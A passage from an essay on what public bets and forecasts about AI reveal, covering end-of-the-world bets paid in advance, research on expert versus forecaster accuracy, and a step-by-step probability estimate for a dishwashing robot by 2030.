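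The need to agree on terms also filters which disagreements become bets. Barnett and Besiroglu answered a forum post about dangerous AI with a bet on seven milestones. The post's author replied that he could imagine AI that was extremely good at writing software but understood the physical world not much better than it did in 2022. Such a system might be dangerous without being able to drive or wash dishes. Another reader thought an AI could become dictator of every country on earth and still be unable to wash dishes. Someone who believed AI would be dangerous could therefore lose a bet on the physical tasks without having been wrong about the danger. Barnett replied that good concrete bets about AI timelines are very hard to devise, and he invited his critics to suggest better ones.

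Some bettors rely on trust instead of precise terms. Caplan has also bet against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, AI has plausibly transformed the world economy, for better or worse, in one of several listed ways. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he himself judges what is plausible. Karnofsky evidently has great trust in Caplan's honesty, but this arrangement makes the bet harder for outsiders to interpret.

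The stakes in these bets are usually too small to make anyone forecast more carefully. The man who took Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet risked $1,500. He said that the money would not change how he lived and that he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously. Andrew Ho's $200,000 stake against explosive economic growth is a rare exception.

People who expect AI to kill everyone can't profit from an ordinary bet on human extinction, whatever the odds, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. They can instead bet on harmless milestones that they expect to come first, as Barnett and Besiroglu proposed, or ask for their winnings in advance.

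### Bets paid in advance

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, gives these further terms:

- The world has not ended if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth".
- Only AI outside human control counts. Caplan wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI that does what its owner wants.
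- If either man dies first, the debt passes to his heirs.

Yudkowsky insisted that the announcement of their bet mention that he strongly preferred the world to survive. Caplan always seemed to win his bets, so Yudkowsky was jokingly trying to save the world by getting him to bet on its survival.

The payments look like even odds, but they don't imply that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 50%. Suppose he values spending a dollar now as much as spending (1 + *R*) dollars a year later. He receives $100, and he repays $200 after *T* years only if the world survives. If *q* is his chance of doom, he breaks even when

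100 × (1 + *R*)ᵀ = (1 − *q*) × 200, so *q* = 1 − (1 + *R*)ᵀ/2

Here *T* is about 13 years. If he doesn't mind waiting for money (*R* = 0), he must think doom is at least 50% likely for the bet to be worthwhile. That threshold falls to about 35% at *R* = 2% and about 6% at *R* = 5%. We therefore can't infer how likely he thinks doom is from the bet without knowing how impatient he is.

The bet is even less informative about Caplan, who calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles by 2030. If the world ends, he will not be alive to miss the $200, and he says he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. Someone who feared AI far more than he does could sensibly have taken his side if they were saving the money anyway and could not earn a real 5.5% elsewhere.

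The bet between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn is a hundred times larger and much shorter. In 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay an inflation-adjusted €20,000 in January 2028 to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo intends the money for animal welfare. Colbourn had told him that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and that, if it arrived, the chance of doom was about 90%. Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction was about one in ten million a year.

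Grilo calculated that he needed at least a 60% chance of receiving the €20,000 to do as well as he would by investing in shares, which have historically returned about 5% a year after inflation and at that rate would turn €10,000 into €12,000 over 3.67 years. He thought he had a 90% chance. Anyone who put the combined chance of extinction and non-payment below 40% could have made the same bet, so it doesn't distinguish his estimate of one in ten million from, say, one in five.

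Colbourn is effectively paying about 21% a year above inflation. One reader pointed out that he would do better to borrow the money from a bank, donate it and repay perhaps €15,000, since a bank loan also goes unpaid if everybody dies. Colbourn answered that he cannot get a bank loan because he has no stable income, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%. Mostly he wanted to show that he was serious, and he would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger completely. He also expected his high-risk investments to more than double by the deadline if the world survived, which would leave him ahead even after losing the bet.

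Another commenter objected that bets made for publicity make all bets a less useful guide to what people believe. The complaint is fair, but Colbourn was open about his motives, and a donation of this size to a cause he cares about is still better evidence of sincerity than a blog post.

The biggest practical difficulty is repayment. A sceptic would like the believer to put the €20,000 somewhere safe, but then the believer would lock up more than he received and gain nothing. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and looked into using his house as security, but he had heard that such a contract would probably not be enforceable. So these bets work only between people who trust each other, which is another selection effect.

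Colbourn has since made a second bet, with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. That would double Caplan's money in under four years, a return of at least 19% a year. Caplan argues that Colbourn should like the terms better than Yudkowsky did, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected. He also says he has never met anyone who predicted doom and claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. Colbourn's difficulty in finding a lender partly explains this, and many people who fear AI think survival is likely enough that they still care about debts.

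All three bets are still open in October 2026. If Colbourn pays Grilo in January 2028, that will be only weak evidence about who judged the risk better. Colbourn put the chance of survival, and so of having to pay, at about 50%, while Grilo was almost certain of survival. The likelihood ratio in Grilo's favour would therefore be about 2.

### Specialists, forecasters and trends

Bets are uneven evidence, so a reader might prefer to rely on whichever sort of forecaster has the best record. People who distrust specialists usually cite Tetlock's earlier research. In a 2005 book, he reported that political experts struggled to predict events in their own fields better than well-informed outsiders did. A later, widely repeated claim is that the best amateurs beat American intelligence analysts by 30%.

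In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), the researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin report that that figure seems to come from an unpublished study, which combined the amateurs' forecasts using a better method than it used for the analysts'. A fair comparison reduced the gap to about 10%, which could have been chance. They also describe a project with 217 questions about infectious diseases, in which experienced forecasters were only 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. Yagudin helps run a forecasting group, so he had no obvious reason to play down the amateurs' advantage.

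In Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study, specialists did better than other participants on nuclear proliferation, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders they scored 0.097 against 0.092, a difference too small to matter. The samples were tiny, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants answered in a hurry and had to choose probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all their answers were zero.

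*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, suggests that this is because proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will miss something important, which is less true of border disputes. If that is right, a roboticist's opinion on whether a robot hand can feel a plate slipping deserves extra weight, but her guess about when investors will lose patience or regulators will relent does not.

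Specialists may also know things that nobody has published. From December 2021, American intelligence agencies were warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, while Metaculus users did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. Employees of an AI company similarly know more than outsiders about what its next model can do, though they also have a reason to exaggerate.

The case for following trends comes partly from studies that score old forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. A forecast counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted interval, so a 20-year forecast could be off by up to six years. About 35% succeeded overall. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, those from models 38%, those from scenarios 30% and those from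 experts' opinions 16%.

That ranking is less reliable than it seems. The figure for experts comes almost entirely from a single 1964 RAND report, whose forecasts included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Among the three documents that relied on numerical trends, success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space. With so few documents, Mullins could not separate the effect of the method from that of the subject. The population of cities, for example, is easier to predict than an invention.

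Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of old forecasts, and its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that we can learn surprisingly little from them, because most were vague, gave no probabilities and could not be compared with a simple rule. Still, forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which is a reason not to shift every technology date in the same direction. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, an earlier assessment by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), found that, of nine characteristics, only a forecast's method and length had a significant effect on its accuracy.

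Average forecast accuracy across all technologies can also mislead. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but that accuracy varied widely across nine fields.

Trends are the best starting point where somebody has measured the same thing for years, as with AI benchmarks. They are nearly useless for forecasting a machine that has never worked, and the choice of period can matter more than the method, as METR's three doubling times showed. Specialists and forecasters therefore still have plenty to disagree about, and discussion may not help. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters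 argued about threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much.

Leech and Yagudin think combining sources is probably the most accurate method. A simple average works well when people have the same information and make random mistakes with it, but it is not extreme enough when they have different information. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that raises her estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but Bayes' rule multiplies their odds of 7/3 to give 49/9, or 84%. If both found the same evidence, 70% is correct. So before combining a roboticist's forecast with a trend and a crowd forecast, a reader has to ask how much the crowd already relied on the other two.

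### Will a robot wash the dishes by 2030?

Barnett and Besiroglu conceded their bets long ago, but their dishwashing milestone, set for 1 January 2030, is still unresolved, and its terms are clearer than those of most claims about robots. A reader could estimate its chances as follows, though the probabilities are judgements and someone else might reasonably choose different ones.

1. **Fix the terms.** The robot must do the whole job, from loading the dishwasher to stacking the cabinet, at close to human speed and with an error rate below 1%. An error is anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish. Barnett and Besiroglu would settle a dispute by emailing the first author of the paper or video and asking whether the system qualifies. A public demonstration is enough, so this is a bet on capability, though one that requires the reliability of a product.

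2. **Start without the experts.** The best system in the 2025 household tests failed 28% of the time, on easier tasks. To get below 1% by the deadline, failures would have to halve nearly five times, or about once every ten months from the end of 2025. Software has improved that fast, but nobody has a long enough record for robots in kitchens. A 30% chance of success seems reasonable, which makes the odds of failure 70/30, or 2.3.

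3. **Add the most relevant sceptic.** Brooks expects robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic" beside that of human hands beyond 2036. He would very probably say so if no dishwashing robot were coming, but he might well say so anyway, and a simple gripper may be good enough for plates. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is about right. The odds of failure rise to 3.5, or 78%.

4. **Discount the others who agree.** Barnett still thought this milestone a good one to bet against after he had given up on the rest, and a reader who worked with robots predicted in 2022 that none would do the dishes by 2030. If all three sceptics have a ratio of 1.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, they are worth 1.25 independent ones. The chance of failure rises only to 79%. Treating them as independent would have made it 89%.

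5. **Correct only for a bias in the same field.** The record for household robots shows no bias towards pessimism, so no correction is justified. Tripling the odds of success, as in the earlier example, would raise the chance from 21% to 44% on the strength of results in mathematics.

6. **Try another starting point.** A reader who began at 50% would finish with a 38% chance of success after hearing the same three sceptics. The choice of starting estimate makes a difference of 17 percentage points, about twice as much as the sceptics' opinions do in the main calculation.

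7. **Decide in advance what would change the estimate.** Tetlock and colleagues recommend that rival experts agree beforehand how far each result should move them, as Christiano did before the Olympiad. Here a good test would be whether anyone publishes a failure rate below 5% for the whole job, with unfamiliar dishes, by the end of 2027. Suppose there is a 60% chance of seeing such a result if a robot is going to meet the deadline, and a 10% chance if not. If the result appears, the chance of a dishwashing robot by 2030 rises from 21% to 61%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 10%.
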